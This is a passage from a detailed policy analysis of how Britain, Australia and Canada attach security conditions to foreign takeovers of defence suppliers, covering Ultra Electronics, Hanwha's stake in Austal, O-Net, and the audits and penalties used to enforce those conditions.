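| Keeping work in the UK | Owner needs approval to move it | Owner must keep a UK facility | Owner must do UK defence contract work in the UK |
| Government director | Yes, with a veto on serious matters | None | Yes, powers unpublished |
| Independent majority on the board | Yes | None | Not mentioned |
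| Security committee | Independent directors only | None | Yes, membership unpublished |
| Plan to avoid ITAR controls | Yes | None | ITAR plan, contents unpublished |
| Forced sale | Yes, in three stated situations | None | Yes, circumstances unpublished |
| Access to intellectual property | Yes | None | Not mentioned |
| Protected articles of association | Yes | None | Not mentioned |

At Ultra PMES, ministers replaced most of the 2022 protections with similar ones. Clifford Chance's *Ain't no place like home* (2025) noted that the government director and the power to force a sale went further than the conditions in other recent defence orders. DLA Piper pointed out that the power to force a sale also goes well beyond the ministry's normal contractual requirement for consent to a change of control. The order also binds ESCO's parent, which is useful because the parent would have to carry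 out the sale.

But the UK government's published terms don't show whether the new government director, at ESCO's subsidiary, has as much power as the 2022 director, who has a veto. The new director may have the same power or just one vote among many. The government's notice also doesn't mention an independent majority on the board, without which a government director could be quite isolated.

The articles of association turned out to be a weaker protection than ministers had suggested. In 2022 the UK government claimed that the strategic objectives would transfer to any future owner, "locking that protection in". A company's articles survive a sale of its shares, but they don't cover assets that the buyer moves to another company. ESCO planned to buy the shares in Ultra PMES and then transfer the assets to its own subsidiary. The notice doesn't indicate whether Ultra PMES was a SecureCo,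 but the 2022 undertakings list the former PMES site at Rugeley among the places doing sensitive work, so a SecureCo should have held at least part of the business. Any protection in that SecureCo's articles would have stopped covering the assets after the transfer unless ministers recreated it in the new company.

Ultra Nuclear lacks the 2025-style protections, but this doesn't prove that ministers dropped any. The example sites in the 2022 undertakings belong to the naval and cyber businesses, so Ultra Nuclear may never have been part of a SecureCo. If it did listed defence work, it would have lost the more general terms, such as the British share of board seats and the warning before a sale, unless a department privately asked Curtiss-Wright to accept them. The requirement to keep a UK facility replaced the ban on moving listed defence work abroad.

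The economic promises should have partly survived both sales. Before completing each sale, Cobham had to get the buyer to sign a deed covering its share of the research spending, research staff and manufacturing jobs. The deed had to last until the three years ended in mid-2025, unless the buyer and the minister agreed on another period. Only a few months of the three years were left by the time of the ESCO order.

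Advent may still own the rest of Ultra. An undated agreement with the Serious Fraud Office appears to treat Ultra's old parent company as a subsidiary of Cobham. If that is still so, the 2022 undertakings continue to apply to the businesses Advent has kept, which may include the cyber sites at Greenford, Gloucester and Farnborough.

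## Attaching conditions to takeovers in Australia and Canada

The Australian and Canadian governments can also approve a foreign takeover on conditions, but they publish much less about those conditions than the British government did for Ultra Electronics. Australia's main recent defence case involves a minority stake in the shipbuilder Austal. The government secured an option to take over the sensitive part of the business before it decided how many shares the foreign investor could hold. In Canada, the minister gained an express power to accept binding national security promises from buyers only in 2024.

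### How the Australian treasurer reviews a purchase

Under the Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975, Australia's treasurer, advised by the Foreign Investment Review Board, decides whether a foreign investment may go ahead. The treasurer considers whether large purchases of any kind are contrary to the national interest, which includes competition, tax and the wider economy as well as security. Since 1 January 2021, foreign investors have also had to notify the treasurer before they start or buy into a "national security business", whatever it is worth.

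The regulations define such a business by what it does. Four of the categories matter most for defence suppliers. They cover a business that:

- develops, makes or supplies critical goods or technology for military or intelligence use
- provides critical services to defence or intelligence personnel
- stores or has access to classified information
- holds personal information about defence or intelligence personnel that could harm national security if someone disclosed it

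The definition also covers some critical infrastructure and telecoms companies. It applies only if the activity is publicly known or a buyer could discover it through reasonable inquiries, because a buyer can't report a secret contract it has no way to discover.

A foreign investor normally needs approval to buy a stake of 10% or more. A smaller stake also needs approval if it comes with influence over the company, such as a right to appoint a director. A foreign group can therefore usually buy 9.9% without approval if it seeks no such influence.

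Australia's treasurer can block a purchase, allow it, or allow it with any conditions the treasurer considers necessary to protect the national interest or national security. Australian law is stronger than British law in one respect. If a national security risk appears after approval, the treasurer can, as a last resort, add conditions or even order a sale. This power covers purchases notified since 2021 and applies only if the investor misled the government, or if the business or its circumstances have changed materially. An owner's later decision to move a factory abroad, as General Electric planned to do at Rugby, might meet that test if the armed forces depended on the factory.

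Australia's treasurer can make a takeover conditional on the acquired company joining the Defence Industry Security Program. The Department of Defence normally applies its security framework to companies through their contracts, so a company that ignores the rules breaches its contract. A takeover condition can extend the framework to a company that has no such contract. The company then takes on the program's reporting duties, so officials continue to receive information about the owner after the purchase. Limiting how many directors the owner may choose requires a separate condition.

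### Hanwha's stake in Austal

Austal builds patrol boats and landing craft at Henderson, near Perth, and ships and submarine modules for the US Navy at its shipyard in Mobile, Alabama. The South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha first approached the company in late 2023, according to *Australia's use of sovereign shareholding in strategic defence* (Moriarty, Bruce and Halstead, 2025), an analysis for the law firm Clayton Utz. Hanwha's early attempts at a full takeover failed. In March 2025 it bought 9.9% of Austal's shares, just under the level that would normally have required approval.

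Hanwha also took out a cash-settled total return swap over another 9.9% of Austal's shares. Under this kind of contract, a broker pays the investor any gain on the shares and the investor covers any loss, but the investor does not own them. The swap therefore doubled Hanwha's financial interest in Austal, but Moriarty and colleagues note that it gave Hanwha no right to acquire the shares.

On 12 December 2025 the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, allowed Hanwha to raise its direct holding in Austal to 19.9%. The Australian Treasury's *Foreign investment decision* (2025) says that the conditions bar Hanwha from going above that figure, limit its access to sensitive information and the storage of such information, and set "stringent criteria" for anyone it nominates to Austal's board. The Treasury did not publish the detailed terms.

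The ceiling matched the stake Hanwha had asked for, and it may not be permanent, because Hanwha could apply again. Austal (2025) told the stock exchange on the day of the decision that going beyond 19.9% to take control would need new approvals from the treasurer and from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which supervises foreign ownership of American contractors with security clearances. The ceiling is also just below the 20% threshold at which Australian company law generally requires an investor to make a formal takeover bid. But without the ceiling, Hanwha could have passed 20% by making such a bid.

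The 19.9% ceiling stops Hanwha from taking over Austal but may still let it block a takeover by someone else. Agreed takeovers in Australia often take the form of a court-approved scheme, which needs 75% of the votes cast. If holders of less than 79.6% of Austal's shares voted, Hanwha's 19.9% would be more than a quarter of the votes, enough to defeat a rival's scheme by itself.

The limits on information probably matter little while Hanwha is only a shareholder, because shareholders have no general right to see a ship's drawings. They would matter much more if Hanwha had a director on the board or worked with Austal on a design. Austal noted that Hanwha had publicly said it would seek both. It is unclear whether "sensitive" covers only classified material or also unclassified designs and prices, which a competing shipbuilder might find just as useful.

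The criteria for a nominee also only restrict whom Hanwha may put forward, and Austal can still refuse to give it a seat. Austal said its board would consider the views of its design partners, the difficulty of running meetings that deal with national security, the cost of extra security measures, and the effect of adding another director who isn't independent. These are reasonable concerns, though a board that has resisted a takeover also has its own reasons to keep the bidder out. The Australian Shareholders' Association (2025) reported that another large shareholder, the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest's Tattarang Ventures, held about 19% and already had two nominees on the board. The association had voted against the second because it thought one was enough.

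The government appears to have set these conditions without involving Austal, the company whose secrets they protect. According to The Nightly's *Austal and Hanwha*, Austal was not consulted during the review, and on the day of the announcement it had not formally received the conditions or even the approval. The treasurer's conditions bind Hanwha as the applicant, but the information is on Austal's computers, and Austal can't help enforce a limit it doesn't know about. Officials may have briefed Austal since then, and the company has its own security obligations in any case.

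### The Commonwealth's option over the Henderson shipyard

The government's strongest protection comes from the Strategic Shipbuilding Agreement, which it settled with Austal four months before the treasurer's decision. Under the agreement, a new subsidiary, Austal Defence Australia, became the government's shipbuilder for smaller naval vessels in Western Australia. The subsidiary will work only on defence shipbuilding projects in that state, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Strategic Shipbuilding Agreement*.

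Austal (2025) set out the main terms in a notice of 5 August. Austal owns all the ordinary shares in the subsidiary, manages it from day to day and keeps the profits. The Commonwealth (federal) government gets a single "Sovereign Share", which carries rights to information, vetoes and, in limited circumstances, the power to give the subsidiary directions. The government is supposed to use these rights to protect its shipbuilding objectives, such as keeping a continuous capability in Australia. Moriarty and colleagues, who are outside lawyers, interpret this to mean that the government could stop Austal from selling the subsidiary or putting the Henderson yard to a use that harmed national defence. Austal's notice does not list the vetoes.

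The Commonwealth also has a call option, a right to buy all of Austal's shares in the subsidiary. It can use the option in limited circumstances, including:

- the end of the Strategic Shipbuilding Agreement
- a third party's acquisition of control of Austal, the parent company
- a third party's acquisition of all or a substantial part of Austal's business or assets
- a third party's acquisition of an interest in more than 20% of Austal, including a "synthetic" interest such as a swap, subject to some exceptions

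If the government exercises the option, Austal must also transfer the Henderson shipyard and its production workforce to the subsidiary, so that it can keep building ships without Austal. An independent accountant sets a fair market price, which is an improvement on the step-in rights at Ultra. If a change of control is in prospect, the government can also take the milder step of requiring the subsidiary to adopt extra governance or security measures, either before exercising the option or instead of it.

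Unlike Britain's special share in BAE Systems, the Sovereign Share is in a subsidiary. The option lets the government remove the Australian naval work from a group whose new owner it distrusts, but does not stop anyone from buying Austal. It may also discourage bidders, since a buyer that wanted Austal for its Australian contracts could lose them soon after the purchase, though it would be paid for them.

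The option is less useful if an owner stays within the limits but runs the yard badly. Poor performance might lead to the agreement being ended, which would let the government buy, but none of the announced triggers is a general finding that the owner has become a security risk. The UK government had that broader power at Ultra. The Australian government would have to rely on the vetoes, its power to give directions, or the treasurer's last-resort power.

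### Where the terms stand

The government and Austal's subsidiary signed the shipbuilding agreement on 28 August 2025 (Baird Maritime, *Australian Government, Austal ink strategic shipbuilding agreement*). When the treasurer approved Hanwha's application in December, the Australian Treasury said safeguards already applied at the subsidiary. There is no public sign that the Commonwealth has used its option.

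The extent of Hanwha's control over Austal is harder to establish. Austal's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) puts the direct holding of Hanwha's investment company at 9.88% on 30 June 2026, and lists the broker Jarden as holding exactly the same number of shares. According to CNA's *Shipbuilder Austal gets $1.2 billion offer for US operations from Hanwha*, Hanwha told Reuters in August that it owned 19.9%, but it also confirmed Austal's account of 9.9% plus a swap. Austal's chairman, however, wrote that the arrangement with Jarden let Hanwha vote another 10%, although a cash-settled swap does not normally carry votes. If the chairman is right, Hanwha already has almost all the voting power that the treasurer approved.

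This uncertainty also affects the conditions, because the Australian Treasury said they would apply "if the proposal goes ahead". If Hanwha has not bought the additional shares, the limits on information and the criteria for a nominee may not bind it yet.

The swap also matters for the Commonwealth's option. Hanwha's shares and swap together come to just under 20%. If Hanwha bought shares up to the 19.9% ceiling and kept the whole swap, its combined interest would be nearly 30%, well above the published trigger. However, Austal said the Commonwealth had agreed to higher thresholds for existing substantial shareholders. Hanwha was one at the time, but Austal did not disclose the thresholds or which shareholders they covered.

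| Term | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hanwha may hold up to 19.9% | Approved in December 2025; direct holding of 9.88% in June 2026 |
| Limits on access to information and its storage | Announced; details unpublished |
| Criteria for a Hanwha nominee | Announced; details unpublished |
| Sovereign Share, with vetoes | Main terms published by Austal; list of vetoes unpublished |
| Commonwealth's option over the subsidiary | No report of its use |

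In August 2026 Hanwha offered between US$1.05 billion and US$1.20 billion for Austal's American business, which these arrangements do not cover, subject to further inspection of the books. Austal says the proposal excludes its listed shares and Australian operations and does not affect the Strategic Shipbuilding Agreement. Austal extended the deadline for a binding offer to 14 October and had received none by its annual meeting, according to International Business Times' *Austal Shares Gain 7.6% as Shipbuilder Updates Investors on Hanwha Talks*. Another investor, Wildcat Infrastructure, had made an indicative offer.

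Austal's confidence about the agreement is hard to reconcile with its own summary of the option. The American business earned about two-thirds of the group's revenue in the last financial year, so selling it seems to count as the acquisition of "a substantial part" of Austal's business. The full deed may exclude such a sale, or the government may have agreed not to act on it. Otherwise, the sale could let the Commonwealth buy the Henderson business even though Hanwha had acquired nothing in Australia.

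The American government would have to approve this sale as well. Hanwha has already claimed that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the American screening body, would not object if it bought 100% of Austal, according to *Hanwha gets nod from Australian Government to increase investment in Austal*. In June 2025 Austal asked the committee whether it had approved 19.9% or 100%, and by December Austal no longer expected a reply. The agency that clears American contractors decides separately, so even a clear answer would not have settled the matter. A foreign investor in a company with shipyards in two countries can therefore have permission from Canberra for one stake and from Washington for a different one.

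### Full foreign ownership at ADI

Australia has also accepted complete foreign ownership of a major defence supplier. ADI was a state-owned company that made munitions and military vehicles and repaired warships. In 1999 the government sold it to a joint venture between Australia's Transfield and France's Thomson-CSF, which later became Thales. Thales bought Transfield's half in 2006, after the treasurer approved the purchase with conditions. The ceiling at Austal is therefore not a general rule for Australian defence companies.

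The ADI purchase came 15 years before the current national security rules. Under those rules, a buyer in Thales's position would have to notify the government whatever the price, because of the work ADI did. The treasurer could also reopen the terms later if the conditions for the last-resort power were met. The French state is a large shareholder in Thales, so officials would have to consider its influence as well as the company's commercial interests.

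### Canada's two tests

The Investment Canada Act contains two tests. Under the first, the government assesses whether a large acquisition is likely to be of net benefit to Canada, considering factors such as jobs, investment, productivity and the role of Canadians in management. Buyers commonly give economic undertakings to win approval. Under the second, which Parliament added in 2009, the government assesses whether an investment could injure national security. A deal can pass one test and fail the other, and a buyer may have to give a separate set of undertakings for each, according to Blakes' *Foreign Investment in Canada* (2026), a law-firm guide.

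Canada's best-known refusal of a defence takeover came under the economic test. In 2008 the American company Alliant Techsystems agreed to pay about C$1.3 billion for the space business of MacDonald, Dettwiler and Associates. The business had built the space shuttle's robotic arm and owned Radarsat-2, a radar satellite that Canada had largely paid for and used to watch its Arctic waters. Opponents feared that an American owner would have to obey American orders about the satellite's images. Jim Prentice, the industry minister, had no national security test to apply, but he refused the sale after finding that it was not likely to be of net benefit to Canada.

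The same sale would probably not face the net-benefit test today. For private buyers from the United States and other countries with a trade agreement, Blakes gives the 2026 threshold as C$2.179 billion in enterprise value (the value of the whole business, including its debt). For state-owned buyers, the threshold is C$578 million in assets. Many defence suppliers fall far below both thresholds, so the minister now has to rely on the national security test when they are sold.

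That test has no minimum value and covers minority stakes and new businesses as well as takeovers. Its weak point is timing, because a buyer below the net-benefit threshold can complete the purchase first and notify the government up to 30 days later. The government then has 45 days from a complete notification to begin a national security review. A review could begin as late as 75 days after the buyer took over, by which time the buyer could have copied the firm's designs. Officials can start sooner only if they learn of the deal.

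### O-Net's two results

In July 2015, the Canadian government ordered O-Net Communications, a Hong Kong company, to give up ITF Technologies, which it had already bought. ITF, a Montreal company, made fibre-optic components and had expertise in fibre lasers, which have military uses. O-Net challenged the order in the Federal Court. After a change of government, ministers agreed to set the order aside and review the purchase again, and they approved it with conditions in 2017.

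The government did not publish the conditions, so the reversal is difficult to judge. Ministers may have found a way to keep ITF's most sensitive knowledge from O-Net, or they may have been more willing than their predecessors to accept the risk. O-Net had also owned the company during much of the dispute, and later conditions could not remove any knowledge it had already gained. The approval establishes that O-Net could remain the owner, but not who could choose the board. O-Net may have kept the right to choose every director, or it may have accepted Canadian directors and a separate security committee.

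### Interim conditions and undertakings

Parliament amended the Act in March 2024, and the new powers took effect that September. During a review, the industry minister can now impose interim conditions needed to prevent harm to national security, after consulting the public safety minister. For example, the minister might order a buyer to keep its engineers out of a laboratory until the review ends. The British order that stopped Ultra from telling Cobham about its government work had the same purpose, but Canada particularly needs this power because so many buyers notify the government after completing the deal.

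The minister can also end the review by accepting undertakings from the buyer, again after consulting the public safety minister. Before the amendment, imposing conditions on national security grounds normally required a cabinet order, as in O-Net's case. Buyers and officials can now agree on terms more simply, though the buyer has to offer undertakings the minister will accept.

According to Blakes, undertakings can separate a sensitive business line from the rest of the company, limit the investor's power to appoint directors and senior officers, or require Canadians on the board and on particular committees. They can also reserve certain jobs for Canadian citizens, require a Canadian security officer, restrict the investor's access to data and buildings, or oblige the company to keep supplying the government.

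Such undertakings could fill several gaps left by parent exclusion. They could restrict the owner's power to replace directors or close the plant, and protect unclassified technology as well as classified documents.

Ministers have used the new power quickly. Blakes reports that six of the 16 national security reviews in the year to March 2025 ended with undertakings, even though the rules were in force for only about half the year. The firm concludes that a well-prepared offer can decide whether a deal goes ahead. That is plausible, since buyers withdrew in 28 of the 76 reviews since April 2020 and the government ordered a sale or closure in another eight. But six cases are few, and nobody outside government can tell whether ministers would otherwise have blocked those deals or allowed them without conditions. The figures also don't show how many cases involved defence. Blakes says critical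 minerals, technology and infrastructure have received the most attention.

A further amendment, not yet in force in July 2026, should deal with late notification. Investors in certain sensitive sectors will have to notify the government before they complete a deal, and then wait. The government hasn't published the list of sectors, but Blakes expects it to include defence supply chains and critical technologies such as artificial intelligence. The rule will also cover some minority stakes, such as those that would let the investor see important unpublished technical information and nominate a director. A shareholder seeking a board seat and joint work on ships, as Hanwha did at Austal, might well have to notify under this rule.

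### What the published terms reveal about the board

Neither country routinely publishes the conditions it attaches to takeovers. The Australian Treasury reports totals for its screening decisions, and the treasurer's statement on Hanwha was unusual. Canada publishes annual totals by outcome and sector, but treats most of what investors tell the government as confidential. Much of what is known about the Commonwealth's option comes from Austal, which has to tell its shareholders about major agreements because it is a listed company. If it had been private, the public might have learned only that the government had "strong safeguards".

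The treasurer did not ban a Hanwha nominee from Austal's board outright, since his brief statement mentions criteria for one. The other directors could easily outvote a single nominee, because Austal listed seven directors in August 2026. But the statement doesn't specify whether a nominee must be an Australian citizen, hold a security clearance or leave the room when the board discusses naval work, or whether the nominee may report back to Hanwha. A nominee who sat through every discussion and briefed Hanwha afterwards would be a serious problem even without winning a vote.

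Austal manages its defence subsidiary from day to day, which suggests that it chooses most of the subsidiary's directors. The published terms don't mention a government director like the one at Ultra. The Commonwealth might be able to demand one as an extra governance measure if someone tried to take over Austal, but Austal's summary doesn't define those measures. In Canada, the fact that an investor gave undertakings doesn't show that they concern the board, since they might deal only with where the company stores its data.

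## Checking that the conditions are kept

Once a government has cleared a supplier or approved its sale, it must check whether the company and its foreign owner are keeping to the terms. Officials in all three countries rely heavily on what companies report about themselves, and send inspectors to check some of it.

### Who signs and who inspects

In Britain, an adviser from the Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC), the unit that grants clearances, visits the company after it signs the contract and before classified work begins. The adviser briefs the board-level contact and the facility security controller, and assesses the threats to the site. The Ministry of Defence then requires a visit every two years if the site holds material up to SECRET, and every year if it holds TOP SECRET. Between visits, the controller must report any breach to the customer immediately, enter it in a register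 and send a full account of the damage. ISAC must also ensure that a foreign-owned supplier keeps its half-British board for as long as it is cleared.

In Australia, the company's chief security officer signs a security report every year on the anniversary of its membership. Officials use a risk-based system to choose some members for a desk audit. They also carry out "deep-dive" audits, visiting the site and inspecting documents to see how far the company follows the rules. The Australian Department of Defence can appoint a third party to do the checking, and members must cooperate. The published rules don't set an interval for either kind of audit, so a company that looks low-risk could go years without one, with only its own signed reports to show that it complies. British companies know roughly when their next site visit is due.

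Canada's Contract Security Program inspects companies when they register, inspects some again on renewal, and returns if it finds a problem. Visits can be scheduled or unscheduled. A facility security clearance lasts no more than a year, which also gives officials a regular chance to recheck the company. The Controlled Goods Program, which covers military equipment whether or not it is classified, works on a five-year cycle. It inspects all new registrants and most of those that renew, in person if they hold controlled goods and by telephone if they don't.

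### What Australia's Auditor-General found

The best independent evidence on any of these systems is the Australian National Audit Office's *Defence's Contract Administration* (2021), the Auditor-General's Report 4 of 2021–22. The auditors found that the department's arrangements for applying the Defence Industry Security Program to its contracts were partially fit for purpose, and that it had not established suitable arrangements for monitoring companies or dealing with those that broke the rules.

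On 24 March 2021 the department had 16,503 active contracts worth A$202.4 billion. It did not know which of them should have required the supplier to join the program, or which did. Many probably didn't need that requirement, since the total included contracts for estate management and consultancy. InnovationAus' *Significant flaws found in Defence’s contractor security vetting* reported that the department told the auditors it had no specific way to check that contracts contained the program's core clauses. Contract managers also couldn't see the membership records, so a manager with a foreign-owned supplier might not have known whether the supplier was a member.

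The department had opened the program to companies without contracts in 2019 and had not prepared for the rush of applications. By June 2021 it had admitted 657 companies and had 591 applications waiting. Of the companies waiting, 237 already held a defence contract, and 153 of those contracts supported a current operation. The backlog shows that work had continued while checks on the suppliers were unfinished. It doesn't show that 237 unvetted firms were handling secrets, because the reform required existing members to reapply, and some of these companies had presumably been members before.

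The Australian National Audit Office found even less checking after admission. The department had completed four deep-dive audits and started five more. Its records showed nine major security incidents, and it had not pursued contractual, financial or criminal penalties for any of them. The auditors also found that it had no documented procedure for deciding when to escalate, so it had no consistent basis for being lenient. A penalty may not have suited every case, and nine cases are too few to establish how strict the department should have been.

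According to the Joint Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade, the department's own review in July 2020 had already identified poor data, too few staff, too little attention to audits and no clear process for non-compliance. The department had begun a three-year improvement plan that October. It accepted all six of the Auditor-General's recommendations and said companies had responded well to its faster processing and better advice.

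### What Australia has fixed

The parliamentary committee opened a follow-up inquiry in September 2022 and held one public hearing. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Report Tabled* (2023), when the committee reported in June 2023, its defence subcommittee chair, Julian Hill, said that national security required the department to enforce strict obligations on industry. The committee asked the department for written proof of progress within a year, including the number of contracts that required membership, the results of auditing a reliable sample of them, and the number of cases that had led to penalties.

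The Australian Government (2024) answered these questions in an update that December. It had made real progress on its administrative systems. Members could now file their annual reports online, and the system flagged late reports and triggered reminders. Contract managers had their own portal and a guide to when membership was necessary. Officials had written a framework for escalating breaches and set up a team for difficult cases, including members with a high risk of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI).

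The data were still incomplete. Officials had identified about 4,000 contracts from July 2023 to October 2024 that required membership, and matched them to members and applicants. They had found another 5,000 or so that might require it, but had not confirmed this with the contract managers. All of these were at the lowest classification, OFFICIAL. Officials counted only 131 active contracts above that level among members and applicants. They found these through a field in the finance data that gives the reason for keeping a contract off the public register. Only 1.2% of the records had an entry in that field, so 131 may well be an undercount. Officials had not checked any of these figures against the contracts themselves.

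The government did not provide the sample audit. It said the department's procurement audits generally checked whether staff had followed the process and didn't look specifically for missing security clauses. It did not say how many cases had led to penalties, but said a pilot would take its first companies through the escalation process in 2025. Three years after the audit, the department had a procedure for punishing breaches but had not published any record of using it.

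The control that governs membership now includes the procedure. The department first tries to settle a breach informally. It can then give formal advice, order specific changes, demand extra reports, or limit, downgrade, suspend or end membership. It can also invoke the breach clauses in the company's contracts. A company that fails to carry out an audit's recommendations by the agreed date can lose its membership for that alone. This is much better than in 2021, because officials can respond to a small failure without threatening to close the business.

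### What Canada's evaluators found

The Canadian evidence comes from two evaluations covering April 2011 to March 2017. The evaluators worked for the department that runs both programs, so they were less independent than Australia's Auditor-General. They used program data, documents, interviews and surveys. About a quarter of those invited to take the surveys responded.

| | Contract Security Program | Controlled Goods Program |
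|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 19 | 18 |
| Usable survey replies | 277 of 1,098 | 292 of 1,106 |
| Companies registered | 20,808 in 2016–17 | About 4,600 in October 2017 |
| Inspections | 8,682 in 2016–17 | 8,006 over six years |
| Most serious reported sanctions for breaches | One clearance revoked after 453 investigations | Individuals prosecuted in two cases; one company's registration suspended |

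Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Evaluation of the Contract Security Program* concluded that the program was safeguarding government information. Annual inspections had risen more than fivefold, from 1,624 in the first year. Most investigations found administrative faults, such as a company advertising its clearance on its website. The one company that lost its clearance had passed work to a subcontractor outside the program.

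The small number of known breaches is weaker evidence of compliance than it looks. Company security officers were less familiar with their duty to report breaches than with most of their other duties. They were also less sure of the rules on subcontracting and on storing classified material, and a program that relies on them to report breaches will miss the ones they don't recognise.

Checks on ownership were another weak point. People interviewed for the evaluation wanted the program to examine companies and their foreign owners more closely. Although the Controlled Goods Program and the Contract Security Program sit in the same branch of their department, the first might suspend a company over its ownership while the second, which usually checked companies less thoroughly, cleared it.

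Yet Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Evaluation of the Controlled Goods Program* found that the program had no formal risk-based approach to assessing foreign ownership. Officials decided whether to carry out an assessment based on the percentage of foreign ownership. That percentage is a poor guide by itself because it misses the influence of a foreign customer or lender. Officials also had some sensible practices, such as tracing ownership trees and automatically assessing owners from certain higher-risk countries, but these were not formal policy. The program also couldn't count the registrations it had refused, because its database recorded the results as free text.

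Inspections under the same program did seem to improve compliance. The share of renewing sites that passed their first inspection rose from 60% to 77% over the six years, and inspectors resolved about 99% of the faults they found. In 2016–17, however, companies that failed an inspection took 144 days on average to comply. Officials also confirmed between 13 and 26 cases of unauthorised access to controlled goods each year, and took civil or criminal action in only a few. Managers believed most of the cases were honest mistakes.

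Companies in the program vet their own employees and are asked to refer high-risk people to officials. These referrals, including optional ones, fell from 97 to 37 a year between 2012 and 2017. Companies may have become better at judging risk or stopped asking. Even when officials advise against an employee, the company makes the final decision.

Both evaluations warned that officials mostly measured the programs' performance by speed. The officials had targets for how many days a clearance or registration should take, but no comparable measure of how much protection the programs provided. A manager under pressure to meet such a target has a reason to skip a difficult question about who owns a company.

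### What Canada has changed since

Officials who run the Controlled Goods Program agreed to assess ownership in tiers, with closer scrutiny depending on the ultimate investor's country. They also promised to explore administrative fines for lesser breaches. The tiers would improve on a simple percentage, but they would still miss influence through a contract or a loan.

The Contract Security Program's managers were less receptive. They argued that faster processing had removed the need for a new framework to balance security and speed, but agreed to review how they examined ownership. They also promised a simpler manual, which appeared in 2020. The manual's ban on owners from ineligible countries and the 2022 notice on foreign control address part of the criticism. But neither shows how thoroughly officials now check companies' answers, and the inspection figures above are nearly ten years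 old.

### Breaking a takeover condition

Governments can punish a broken takeover condition much more severely than a lapse under a clearance programme. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, failing to comply with a final order without a reasonable excuse is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. The government can instead fine a business up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

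Australian law allows up to ten years in prison for breaching a condition of a foreign investment approval. The highest civil penalty is 2.5 million penalty units, which came to A$825 million at the rate of A$330 a unit set in November 2024.

Canada enforces its Investment Canada Act through the courts. If an investor ignores a minister's demand to comply, a judge can order it to sell the business or pay up to C$25,000 for each day of the breach. A large defence group could treat a full year of these penalties, about C$9 million, as a business expense, so the power to order a sale matters more.

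These maximum penalties deter an owner only if it expects officials to notice a breach. The strongest arrangements put someone inside the company, such as the government's director at Ultra or the observer at Gardner. Without such a person, officials depend on notices from the company and any reports the order requires.

Outsiders can learn little about compliance from the published notices. The UK government has amended the orders on Gardner and Agile Analog, but readers can't tell from a new deadline or a clarified requirement whether a company had broken the original terms.

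### Contesting a decision

A company that loses a clearance may lose much of its business, so it matters whether it can find out why. In Britain, ISAC must record its reasons for refusing a clearance, but the Ministry of Defence warns that national security may prevent it from sharing them with the company. If it doesn't share them, a foreign owner could offer to change the board without knowing whether the board was the reason for the refusal. The clearance policy has no section on appeals.

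Australia promises companies more. Before the department refuses, limits, downgrades, suspends or ends a membership, it must give the company a reasonable opportunity to respond in writing. The company can then ask for a review, and officials must tell it which review routes are open. The control doesn't specify how much evidence the company may see, and a right to respond is less useful if officials describe the concern only as "foreign influence". But the company can at least correct a factual mistake about its shareholders before the decision takes effect.

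In Canada, the need for secrecy has affected who decides whether a high-risk employee can have access to controlled goods. Managers of the Controlled Goods Program told the evaluators that they lacked the authority to bar such an employee. They were also wary of having that authority, because they often couldn't disclose their reasons and feared legal liability. The government therefore gives advice, and the employer carries the risk of acting on it. This protects the intelligence behind the advice, but it leaves the decision with a company that may want to keep a skilled engineer.

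A buyer subject to a British final order can challenge it in the High Court, though FTDI's failure there shows the limits of that route. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since an explanation could reveal a source. But many concerns about ownership rest on company registers and contracts that the owner has already seen, and officials could discuss those without revealing secrets.

### Why breaches go unnoticed or unpunished

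The most basic weakness in all three countries is that they rely on companies to report their own changes of ownership. If a company says nothing, officials may not find out until their next visit, and perhaps not even then, because inspecting a factory doesn't reveal a change in a holding company abroad. The company may not know about the change either. Australia's online system can identify a late report, but not one that arrives on time and leaves out a shareholder. Officials need to compare declarations with company registers and tax records, both at the first check and afterwards.

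Inspectors also tend to examine what is easiest to inspect. The Ministry of Defence defines assurance as an assessment of physical, personnel and cyber security. Canadian inspectors look at how a company stores documents and protects its computers. Australia's deep dives also cover governance, though the program's governance requirements mostly concern security staff, training and risk documents. These checks are necessary, but an owner can misuse its power without breaching any of the security measures they cover.

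The Halifax sonar company's parent removed the director who was firmest about refusing it a drawing. An inspector would find the drawings in the safe, the access list up to date and a properly screened replacement on the board. To discover the problem, the inspector would have to read the board minutes, ask why the director left and perhaps speak to that director in private. British officials assess whether directors are acceptable and repeat their checks when the board changes. That is closer to what is needed, but the officials still examine who the directors are more than what they decide.

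The obvious penalty for a serious breach may hurt the customer as much as the owner. An Australian company that loses its membership can no longer receive or keep classified material or work on projects that require membership. If it is the only maker of a submarine part, the navy loses its supplier. The Australian Department of Defence has its security officials consult the relevant contract managers before limiting, suspending or ending a membership. This is prudent, but it gives the people who most need the equipment a chance to argue for leniency.

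That may help explain why the Australian and Canadian reviews found so few penalties, though most of the breaches may simply have been minor. Nobody outside government can tell how much each explanation contributes. Either way, officials need penalties that punish the owner without stopping work at the factory, such as a fine on the parent company or an order to replace a director. Takeover law provides for such fines, but a clearance programme can usually impose them only if they are written into the contract.

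## Judging which arrangement is lighter and which is stronger

To compare the three countries, suppose a private group from a NATO country buys all the shares in a sonar manufacturer. The company has 400 staff, about as many as the naval business ESCO bought from Ultra, and keeps SECRET drawings at its only factory. Only the country where the factory is located changes between versions of the case.

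Each government has published clearance rules that apply to any company with this kind of work. A minister reviewing a takeover can add conditions but doesn't have to. A comparison that doesn't separate the standard rules from these optional conditions will overstate how strict a country usually is or understate how strict it can be.

### The sonar maker in each country

In Britain, the sonar maker would need a half-British board and could show classified drawings only to people at the parent who had clearance, a need to know and approval. The buyer would also have to notify the government and wait. The minister could then impose a single condition, as at Ultra Nuclear, or conditions close to the full set of promises Cobham gave. Dechert also found orders requiring security audits and, at the phone company Manx Telecom, a senior executive to oversee a new cyber security group.

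The published Australian rules reserve no board seats for Australians. But officials removed classified content from the public version of the Department of Defence's *Defence Industry Security Program* (2026), so a stricter rule about boards could exist. The sonar maker would need a chief security officer with a clearance, and would have to report changes to its owners, board and financial structure. The buyer would also have to notify the treasurer, who could attach conditions to the purchase.

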